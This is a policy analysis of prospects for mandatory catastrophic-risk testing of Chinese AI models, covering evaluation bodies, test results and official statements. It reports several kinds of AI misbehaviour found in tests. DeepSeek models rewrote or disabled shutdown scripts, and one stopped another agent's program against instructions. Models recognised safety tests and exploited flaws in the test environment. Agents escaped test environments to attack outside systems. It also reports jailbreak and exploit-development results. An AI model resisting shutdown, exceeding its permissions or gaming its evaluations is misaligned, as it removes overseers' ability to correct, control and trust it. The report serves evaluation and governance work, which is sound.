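The two organisations also tried out their approach on about 20 Chinese and Western models, and Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* describes the resulting assessment, which is roughly 100 pages long. According to Elmgren and colleagues, Chinese researchers had previously done little work on dangers such as strategic deception and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They add that the laboratory used testing software from UK AISI, so at least some of the tools for a Chinese testing regime already exist and are free.

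Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 resembled the middle row of the table for two weeks, after which anyone could download the model. The framework poses a serious difficulty for Chinese developers in general. If a model between the two lines needs controlled access, a company that followed the framework strictly could not publish the weights, even if the model was well short of the red line. That would hurt a company that makes its name through open models, which may be one reason why leading developers have not published similar policies.

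The framework is also only a proposal. Shanghai AI Laboratory can apply it to its own models, but it can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba run the tests or respect the lines.

### From pledge to law

Chinese regulators have turned industry pledges into rules before. Singer writes that AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials, drew up recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline in 2019 and 2020. These became the basis for China's 2022 and 2023 rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A similar gap of two to four years would put a rule based on the 2024 commitments between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. But two cases are weak evidence, and both concerned online content, where the CAC already had clear authority.

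Regulators could easily turn the second pledge into a one-sentence rule requiring developers to red-team every large model before release. But if they copied the pledge's wording, companies could comply by testing for bias, false medical advice and banned content, as many already do. To cover catastrophic risks, the rule would need to take its list of dangers and its thresholds from another source, and the Shanghai framework is the obvious domestic one.

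The companies' conduct is also a good argument for having a law. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has said that China's approach to frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang said it relies mostly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting promptly to the authorities. So far, this approach has produced one well-documented delay of two weeks and very few published results.

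Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, most of them will not test seriously for catastrophic risks until a regulator requires it, but they probably would then. Some people at the conference said American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with less of it for testing. This may explain why some tests are small or missing, but not why companies publish so few of their results, since publishing takes almost no computing power.

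Competition makes voluntary testing harder to sustain. Z.ai lost two weeks because it measured a dangerous ability and acted on the result, while a rival that skipped the test could have released its weights without that delay. A law that required both companies to test, and to hold models back at the same threshold, would remove the rival's advantage.

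## What tests of Chinese models show, and who could run them

A law requiring catastrophic-risk testing would need tests that work and people who can run them. Private groups and foreign governments already test Chinese models for dangerous capabilities. They have found that the models can help with hacking and some laboratory work, and that the models' safeguards often fail when someone tries to bypass them. But the people who know most about this testing have no power over whether a model is released.

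### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025.

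Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability tests include answering questions about cyberattacks, solving hacking puzzles and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it withstands jailbreaks and how honest it is. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions.

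A risk index combines the two scores and is highest for a capable model with weak safeguards. The index can therefore rise because models become more capable or because their safeguards weaken. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so for these models the capability score is probably the better guide to how much harm someone could do.

In the year before the opening report, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Among Chinese models, the risk indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families peaked early and then fell in the three misuse areas (cyberattack, biology and chemistry), while that of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Safeguards in biology were poor across the industry. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the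 time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

AI Safety in China reported in May that Chinese models' safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while their safety on loss-of-control risks stagnated. One plausible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse, and the Chinese content test rewards them for it. No regulator holds back a model for lying to its users or resisting shutdown.

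On 12 August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase was much larger than the previous year's, but some of it may come from a change in measurement. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and new benchmarks or a new formula could raise an index even if the models stayed the same. Crossing the threshold had no legal consequences for the developers.

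### Tests by the American and British governments

Foreign governments' published tests are more detailed, at least for cyberattacks. In their July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench as well as the simulated attack on a company network. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models.

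| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to the point of arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but Chinese open-weight models were improving quickly. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills in June, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

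The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits or the attack. Some attackers might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

CAISI (2026) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, but about eight months behind the American frontier on CAISI's combined measure of capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If an American model acquires a dangerous ability, this lag might give Chinese regulators some months to prepare before a Chinese open-weight model acquires it too. The lag may be shorter for particular skills, though, and a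 developer can train for one deliberately, as Z.ai did with cyber skills in GLM-5.3.

Chinese officials might distrust results from a rival government's testing centre, especially results that favour American companies. But ExploitBench is public, so a Chinese institute could run it and check the scores.

The timing of the Kimi K3 test suggests that a regulator could do a useful cyber test between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, though they called the assessment preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 would also have been long enough for a useful cyber test.

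### Tests of DeepSeek by Chinese groups

In November 2026, the Chinese group Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an unusually broad test of a Chinese model. It covers cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work and paid a fee agreed in advance, but could not revise or veto the findings. This was a real change for DeepSeek, which had failed every catastrophic-risk category in the Future of Life Institute's index a few months earlier.

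DeepSeek's model was less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thinks it may help users troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

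The model's safeguards were a bigger concern. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails around the model improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With these guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails off.

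Concordia also tested whether the model would let people shut it down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found something similar in a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. AsiaOne reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that agent.

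The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly working to finish its task and would follow a clear instruction to allow shutdown. That is reassuring about why it acted as it did, but less so about its use in practice, because many people who deploy an agent won't think to include that instruction.

Both groups used DeepSeek's programming interface and had no special access to the models. Fangcun received no money or free computing power from the company. Concordia published its assessment more than three months after the date in the model's version number, 0813, so the results probably came too late to affect the release.

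Concordia's contract with DeepSeek could be a model for mandatory testing by outside assessors, because DeepSeek paid for the testing but did not control the result. A tester that hopes for another contract would still have some reason to be lenient, even if its current fee is fixed. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the tester itself.

### Who in China could run a mandatory test

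The CAC can delay a public AI service, but its experience is mainly in regulating content. The organisations that know more about dangerous capabilities cannot require developers to give them access to a model.

| Organisation | Official status | What it tests | Can it demand a model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulator | Mainly content | Yes, for public services |
| CAICT | Research institute under MIIT | Hallucinations, coding models and agents so far | No, companies volunteer |
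| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Research centre led by MIIT | Is building a benchmark of 31 risks | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Weapons, cyberattack, deception, self-replication and other extreme risks | Only its own models |
| CnAISDA | Network of research institutes | No model testing of its own as of June 2025 | No |
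| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Misuse, manipulation and loss of control | No, companies can hire it |

#### The institutes under MIIT

CAICT is the most obvious candidate to run an official test. It has a central role in standards, safety evaluations and company commitments, according to AI Safety in China. It also tested coding models in 2025.

In February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The 2024 version covered content, attacks on models, and applications. The new version adds "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. A regulator could use the benchmark as a starting point for a domestic list of catastrophic risks to test.

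But CAICT had not yet tested most of this list. Its published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, which was less than the original benchmark was supposed to cover. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when the rest would follow.

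CAICT may have written the benchmark before it had the staff and methods to use all of it. Companies also have little reason to volunteer for the harder tests. According to ChinAI, the 2026 round includes another test of coding models, so coding is probably the part of the benchmark that CAICT could turn into a legally required test soonest.

The other MIIT-linked project, the safety benchmark announced in July 2026, is less promising. The research centre wants a standard testing platform that helps industry comply with the rules. Chen reported that it plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", which feeds a system many unusual inputs. Like the content-safety standard, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, so the project may mostly be a better way of running the existing test.

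#### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory has more experience assessing catastrophic risks. It assessed models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between agents, and published the results alongside the framework it wrote with Concordia. None of the models crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow lines.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. So the people who could design a catastrophic-risk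 test are already in charge of writing China's AI safety standards, but they still can't make a model's release depend on the result.

The laboratory would also have a conflict of interest as an official tester, because it develops its own models. Alibaba or DeepSeek might object to giving an unreleased model to a competitor. The laboratory could avoid this by writing the tests and letting another institute run them.

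#### The safety association

CnAISDA does a different job from the British and American institutes, although it looks like their Chinese counterpart. The Carnegie Endowment described it in June 2025 as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. It brings existing institutions together, so the government does not have to choose one of them as the national safety institute. Its prominent members include Fu Ying, a former senior diplomat. Its leaders say the government supports it, and Carnegie finds this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear.

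Carnegie also found that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. It might coordinate testing by its members or help negotiate recognition of foreign tests. It would need technical staff and a legal mandate to run a mandatory test.

#### Closing the expertise gap

No Chinese organisation in the table has both the knowledge to run these tests and the power to delay a release. The simplest solution would be for the CAC to keep its power over registration and rely on specialist institutes for the tests. Outside assessment is optional under the content-safety standard, but a regulator could require it for the most capable models.

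Testing capacity would be a problem if the requirement covered every generative AI service. China registers hundreds of them a year, and a test as thorough as the one given to Kimi K3 takes experts and a lot of computing power. A threshold based on capability or computing power would leave far fewer models to test, many of them from the same few companies.

China can mobilise testers quickly when officials see a danger. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run themselves, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. MIIT's vulnerability database warned about it on 5 February, and CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security followed in March. The AIIA tested the security of cloud platforms that offered OpenClaw, and TC260 drafted a guide to using it safely. Testing models for biological weapons risks would take longer to organise, because the OpenClaw response dealt with ordinary security problems,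 such as malicious plug-ins and data leaks, for which China already had specialists.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators. They don't think open-source models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. A centre that starts work before such a jump would have time to develop its methods, but it would still need access to models before developers publish the weights.

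### What would make a legal test difficult

A regulator could now require serious efforts to draw out a model's abilities, and could test some altered versions of open-weight models. It would be harder to stop models from recognising tests, or to test for weapons knowledge that governments keep secret.

#### Models that recognise tests

Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones in a few months. The American model Claude 4.5 Opus, from Anthropic, scored almost 80% on this measure. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro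 among the Chinese models that could tell they were being tested.

DeepSeek's model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. This makes a good test result harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour in response.

Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised its shutdown test, and urged caution in interpreting the result. Fangcun gave a similar warning. It isn't clear which way recognising a test biases the figures. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might disable a shutdown script because it treats the situation as fictional.

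Regulators could require testers to check the model's reasoning and report how often it recognised a test, as Concordia did. They could also ask for more realistic scenarios. These steps would make the results easier to interpret, but a low rate of bad behaviour would still not prove that a model is safe.

#### Weak efforts to draw out abilities

A test can also miss an ability if the testers give the model too few attempts or poor tools, or if the model refuses the task. Testers who use only a public interface have limited ways to get around refusals.

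A Chinese rule could require developers to give testers a version of the model that does not refuse requests, along with the tools and computing power that a serious attacker might use. This needs no scientific breakthrough, because developers control their models before release and could provide such a version in a secure environment. The rule would also need to set a minimum level of testing effort, at least where companies test their own models.

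Testers also have to check how a model got its answers. In Concordia's tests, DeepSeek's model showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment. This can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, although finding such flaws is also a relevant skill. Concordia audited its logs for this behavior, and an official tester could do the same.

#### Secret weapons knowledge

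Public benchmarks can measure general skills that are useful for making weapons. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reported that four models had outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols by late 2025. Once models pass that level, their scores are a poor measure of how much closer they would bring a novice to a working weapon. Measuring that would require uplift studies with real participants and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

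Public tests also omit some of the most important details, because publishing them would help people make weapons. Specialists with access to classified information would have to write the questions and judge the answers. In China, those specialists presumably work for military and other state institutes. Concordia's monitor has no category for nuclear weapons, although TC260 has warned about them since 2024.

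A regulator could now require tests of what models know about publicly known biology and chemistry. To test for classified knowledge, the CAC would need help from parts of the state that have no role in AI registration. Developers might also have to hand over their models without learning exactly why the models failed.

#### Open weights that change after the test

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that malicious users can alter an open-weight model after its release. A developer's test of the original may therefore not apply to the version attackers use.

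Testers can use current methods to deal with part of this problem before release. They can remove the model's refusals themselves, and they can also retrain the model on a modest amount of hacking or biology data, as an attacker might.

No test can cover every later change to a model, such as retraining it with better data or connecting it to tools that did not exist when it was released. The pass mark would therefore need a safety margin, so that a model just short of a dangerous ability does not pass. Nobody yet knows how large that margin should be, and a cautious one would keep some useful models from being published.

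## What leaders and regulators have said

Chinese regulators could start with the tests that already work if the country's leaders wanted them to. In 2026, Xi Jinping, the State Council and the CAC all spoke publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Only the State Council called for better rules on testing, and it did not say what to test for.

| Speaker | Official wording | In English | Who has to do what |
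|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 17 July 2026 | 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | Measures to prevent loss of control need timely improvement | Nobody in particular |
| State Council meeting, 29 June 2026 | 完善科技伦理、测试认证等制度规则 | Improve the rules on science and technology ethics, testing and certification | The government should improve its rules, with no ministry or deadline named |
| Ministry of State Security, 5 August 2026 | 每一位用户都应提高警惕 | Every user should be more vigilant | Users should protect their data |
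| Wang Lihong of the CAC, 1 September 2026 | 极端失控风险需要高度警惕 | The risk of extreme loss of control calls for high vigilance | Nobody in particular |

### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi has more authority than anyone else in the table. Officials take their priorities from his speeches, but the speeches do not legally bind companies.

Xi used to discuss AI mostly in study sessions of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, and outsiders saw only summaries, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and may have given it the same warning.

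AI Safety in China reported that Xi promoted a Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization in international meetings in 2025. At another study session in January 2026, Xi warned about losing control of future technologies in general.

Xi went further in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), the second of four main points is about risk. Xi called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Near the end, according to the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control need to be improved. Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control in relation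 to AI specifically.

It is less clear what Xi meant by "controllable", which Arcesati notes can refer in Chinese AI policy to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi did not describe a machine that resists its operators, but he did distinguish between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, thinks this overlaps with the Western distinction between AI that pursues the wrong goals and AI that people misuse.

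Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly, near the end of their remarks, whereas Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu's explanation, also in DigiChina, is that decision-makers saw model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. If that is right, official interest in testing should grow as Chinese models improve.

Still, Xi did not mention testing. Laws could require a test before release, but monitoring, warnings and emergency response mostly deal with models that people already use. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists the same measures and doesn't make testing mandatory either.

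Xi was much more precise about other subjects than about safety, for which his speech set no measurable target. He promised that over the next five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

### The State Council and a possible gate on releases

Premier Li Qiang chaired the State Council's meeting on 29 June. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, the meeting called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for a safety supervision system that adapts to new technology and treats AI differently by tier and category. Although Xi outranks Li, the meeting is better evidence about testing than Xi's remarks because the State Council can issue binding regulations.

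The much shorter English version, Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), omits these phrases and says only that the meeting urged efforts to "uphold the bottom line of AI security" and cooperate internationally. This suggests that the State Council's words on testing were not meant mainly to impress foreigners, which makes them somewhat more credible than a line in a conference speech.

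The consultancy Trivium China took them as a sign of a major change. In *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), it predicted that Beijing was getting ready to "gate" model releases, meaning that developers would need official clearance first. After Xi's speech, Trivium's Kendra Schaefer made a similar forecast in DigiChina, where she expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release, both in the immediate future. Because both forecasts come from the same firm, the second adds little independent support.

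Trivium's reading fits the wording fairly well, because the State Council mentioned the three things a gate needs: a test, a way to certify the result, and tiers that determine which models face the strictest treatment.

But the same wording fits a much smaller change. Public chatbots in China must already pass the registration procedure before release, and the Chinese word for "improve" (完善) usually implies that the rules already exist. The State Council could be asking for a better content-safety test, or for more voluntary certificates like those CAICT already offers. The report on the meeting doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it doesn't say that a model must pass anything before release.

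When the State Council discussed AI at the meeting, it focused mostly on speeding it up. It wanted faster work on key technologies, very large computing clusters and quicker commercial use. The comments Xinhua printed from two researchers, both at institutes under the NDRC, were about growth and competitiveness. A government official could easily conclude from this that safety rules should support these goals without slowing them down.

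China might also restrict advanced AI models for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to Asia Society, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering tighter export controls on these models. China had new AI export controls by late October, though Concordia AI said they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Officials can use export controls to hold back a model because it is valuable, without knowing whether it could help someone make a weapon.

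The June meeting would be stronger evidence if a ministry had begun to carry out the meeting's instructions on testing. One of MIIT's research centres announced a safety benchmark in July, but it covers no dangerous capabilities, and MIIT may have planned it before the meeting. Concordia AI's newsletter had no headline announcing a testing requirement between July and 29 October 2026. A requirement for all developers of advanced models would probably have made a headline, but a pilot or a minor notice might not have.

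A ministry also probably cannot legally add to companies' duties based only on a press report of a meeting, so the State Council would have to issue something more formal.

### Warnings from the CAC and the security services

The CAC has described the dangers in more detail than Xi or the State Council. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference on 1 September. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives the official Chinese wording:

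1. AI systems are hard to explain and make errors that engineers struggle to trace.
2. Some frontier models have become much better at finding software flaws, and "extreme" loss of control is becoming a real risk.
3. Agents with broad permissions can act on their own, and attackers can take them over.
4. People can misuse AI to spread harmful content or to enter risky fields such as biology and genetics, and AI is also reducing demand for some kinds of labour.
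5. Some countries abuse their technological power through export controls and other means.

Wang's second point was that agents had escaped from test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. This is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control, and it is harder to dismiss as science fiction because a regulator is describing something that has already happened.

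On biology, Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields with high ethical risks and might lead people to cross the limits of research ethics. That could include making a pathogen, but Wang did not mention weapons, so the point is weaker than it first appears. The ethics review procedure would be a natural place to deal with a research ethics problem, but it requires no particular test.

In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight these risks. The white paper also covers biological, nuclear and cyber threats but does not connect them with AI, and it contains no requirements or recommendations for AI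 developers.

Wang also accused unnamed countries of producing untrue reports on other countries' models to smear them. The CAC would therefore probably refuse to block a Chinese model on the basis of a foreign government's test results. This could make a domestic test more attractive to officials, but it could also make them suspicious of such testing altogether.

CCTV News' *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) reproduces a notice that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued after the OpenAI incident. The ministry describes the break-in at Hugging Face in detail and warns that the consequences would be unthinkable if such attacks spread to government, finance or energy. Neither the ministry nor Wang announced a rule.

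The ministry's advice is surprisingly modest given this alarming account. It tells people not to type identity numbers into AI tools, give AI full access to their devices or believe everything AI writes, and reminds officials to keep secrets off the internet. None of this would stop a model from escaping a developer's test environment, and the ministry asks nothing of developers in the notice.

In September the minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen is a powerful official, and such a system could include tests. But one of the six main risks listed in his essay was a threat to the security of China's political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. If his ministry designed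 the system, it might give political stability at least as much attention as weapons or loss of control.

State media have sometimes come closer to arguing for mandatory testing. In August, Cao (2026) argued in the state newspaper Guangming Daily (*当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*) that governments can no longer rely on companies to regulate themselves and on fixing problems afterwards. This is a good argument for testing models before release. But Cao applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the state security ministry's example was also American, so Chinese readers could accept the argument and still see no need to test DeepSeek's models.

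### Signs that priorities have changed less

Visitors to the conference where Xi spoke came back with mixed impressions. People close to China's regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's report on the conference, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin found that regulators paid little attention to weapons and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Developers found the existing rules burdensome.

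Paul Triolo, another contributor, was more hopeful. He called Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking and thought China's safety community had matured a lot in a year. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo thought China had largely settled whether it needs dedicated safety institutions and was now working out how to divide the tasks among them.

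Both accounts can be right, because they mostly describe different people. Triolo wrote largely about researchers and institutes that already work on safety, while Graylin's sources were closer to the officials who would write a rule and the companies that would have to follow it. Graylin's account is therefore probably the better guide to what will happen soon, although it rests on private conversations with unnamed people.

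Graylin also thought that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in China, and that proposals about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons had a better chance. If he is right, a first testing rule might cover misuse but not the behaviour that Xi and Wang warned about.

CAICT, the institute under MIIT, gave loss of control a fairly low rank in its November 2025 report on AI safety. It sorted risks by how severe they are, how likely they are, and how mature the technology behind them is, as AI Safety in China explains:

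| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Medium to low |

CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. It did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although its president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed these risks.

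This ranking is useful evidence about late 2025, but it may be out of date. Loss of control ranked low mainly because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term, and eight months later AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. Using the same method today, CAICT could rank at least some kinds of loss of control higher. It had already added loss of control to its own benchmark by February 2026.

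Outside CAICT, the general mood seems calmer than in the United States. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), on the Singaporean news site CNA, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. People who believe this might support testing as a way of governing AI, but are less likely to see testing as urgent.

### Calls for a slowdown and talks with Washington

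In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

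Xinhua presented the foreign ministry's reply as a response to the calls for a slowdown. But Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world, and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) treats the reply mainly as a response to that part of the essay. Guo may have been objecting more to the attack on China than to the idea of caution.

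Guo's reply does not rule out mandatory testing, since a country can test its models and still release the safe ones quickly. But a test that sometimes blocks a release will slow some developers down. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up with the United States. Chinese officials would probably accept a test they designed themselves more readily than a limit proposed by an American company.

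The two governments have also discussed AI safety with each other. AI received only light attention when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said afterwards that the two countries had set up an AI dialogue, which might hold its next meeting in two months, around late November.

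Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, with contact points, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents.

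None of this involves testing models in China before release, since a notification system deals with incidents that have already happened. It might still affect testing indirectly. A government can only report incidents it knows about, so China might start by requiring companies to report dangerous behaviour, and their reports could later help officials decide what to test for.

The talks could lead more directly to testing if the two countries agreed to recognise each other's results. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluations, similar to what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. China would then have a reason to make its tests credible to others.

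There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Twelve days before the meeting in New York, American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying the output of American models on a large scale, which China denied. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that only strong pressure through export controls could change this. If McGuire is right, what Chinese officials say in these talks is poor evidence of what they would require at home.

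### Which announcements have led to rules

Official statements are weak evidence of future law partly because they are broad. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and it has more often referred to public order than to loss of control over AI. When Xi asks for *anquan* AI, the CAC can respond by filtering more content and the security services can respond by guarding more secrets, and neither has to test models for dangerous capabilities.

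Even a promise of a specific law may not lead to one. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, according to AI Safety in China, and there was still no official draft by mid-2026. The 2023 announcement was considerably more precise than anything Xi or Wang said in 2026.

Announcements have been more reliable when an agency had already begun work on a specific text. The rules on AI companions took effect seven months after the CAC published its draft, and a mandatory standard for AI agents was on the national drafting plan two months after three agencies promised one. The CAC softened the companion rules before finalizing them, but companies knew from the first draft roughly what kind of duty to expect.

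A leader's proposal can also be carried out quickly if it is for something specific to build. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, about a year after China proposed it. But this example is a limited guide to whether China will require testing, because a foreign policy project that offers training to other countries is much easier to launch than a testing requirement that Chinese companies might resist.

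An instruction assigning catastrophic-risk testing to named ministries would be a significant step. Unless the State Council tells the CAC and MIIT to work together, each can reasonably wait for the other. A deadline would also help, because officials would have to explain a delay.

Public funding for testing would be stronger evidence of government concern than another speech, because serious tests are expensive and a government that only wanted to look concerned would have little reason to pay for them. A draft rule on dangerous capabilities would be even stronger evidence.

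## Would mandatory testing conflict with industrial policy?

The State Council called for better testing rules in June 2026, but it has also told every ministry and province to spread AI through the economy. If a testing requirement seriously slowed that effort, officials would probably weaken or drop it. The tests look affordable and fairly quick, but deciding what to do with an open-weight model that fails one is a harder problem.

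### What the government wants from AI

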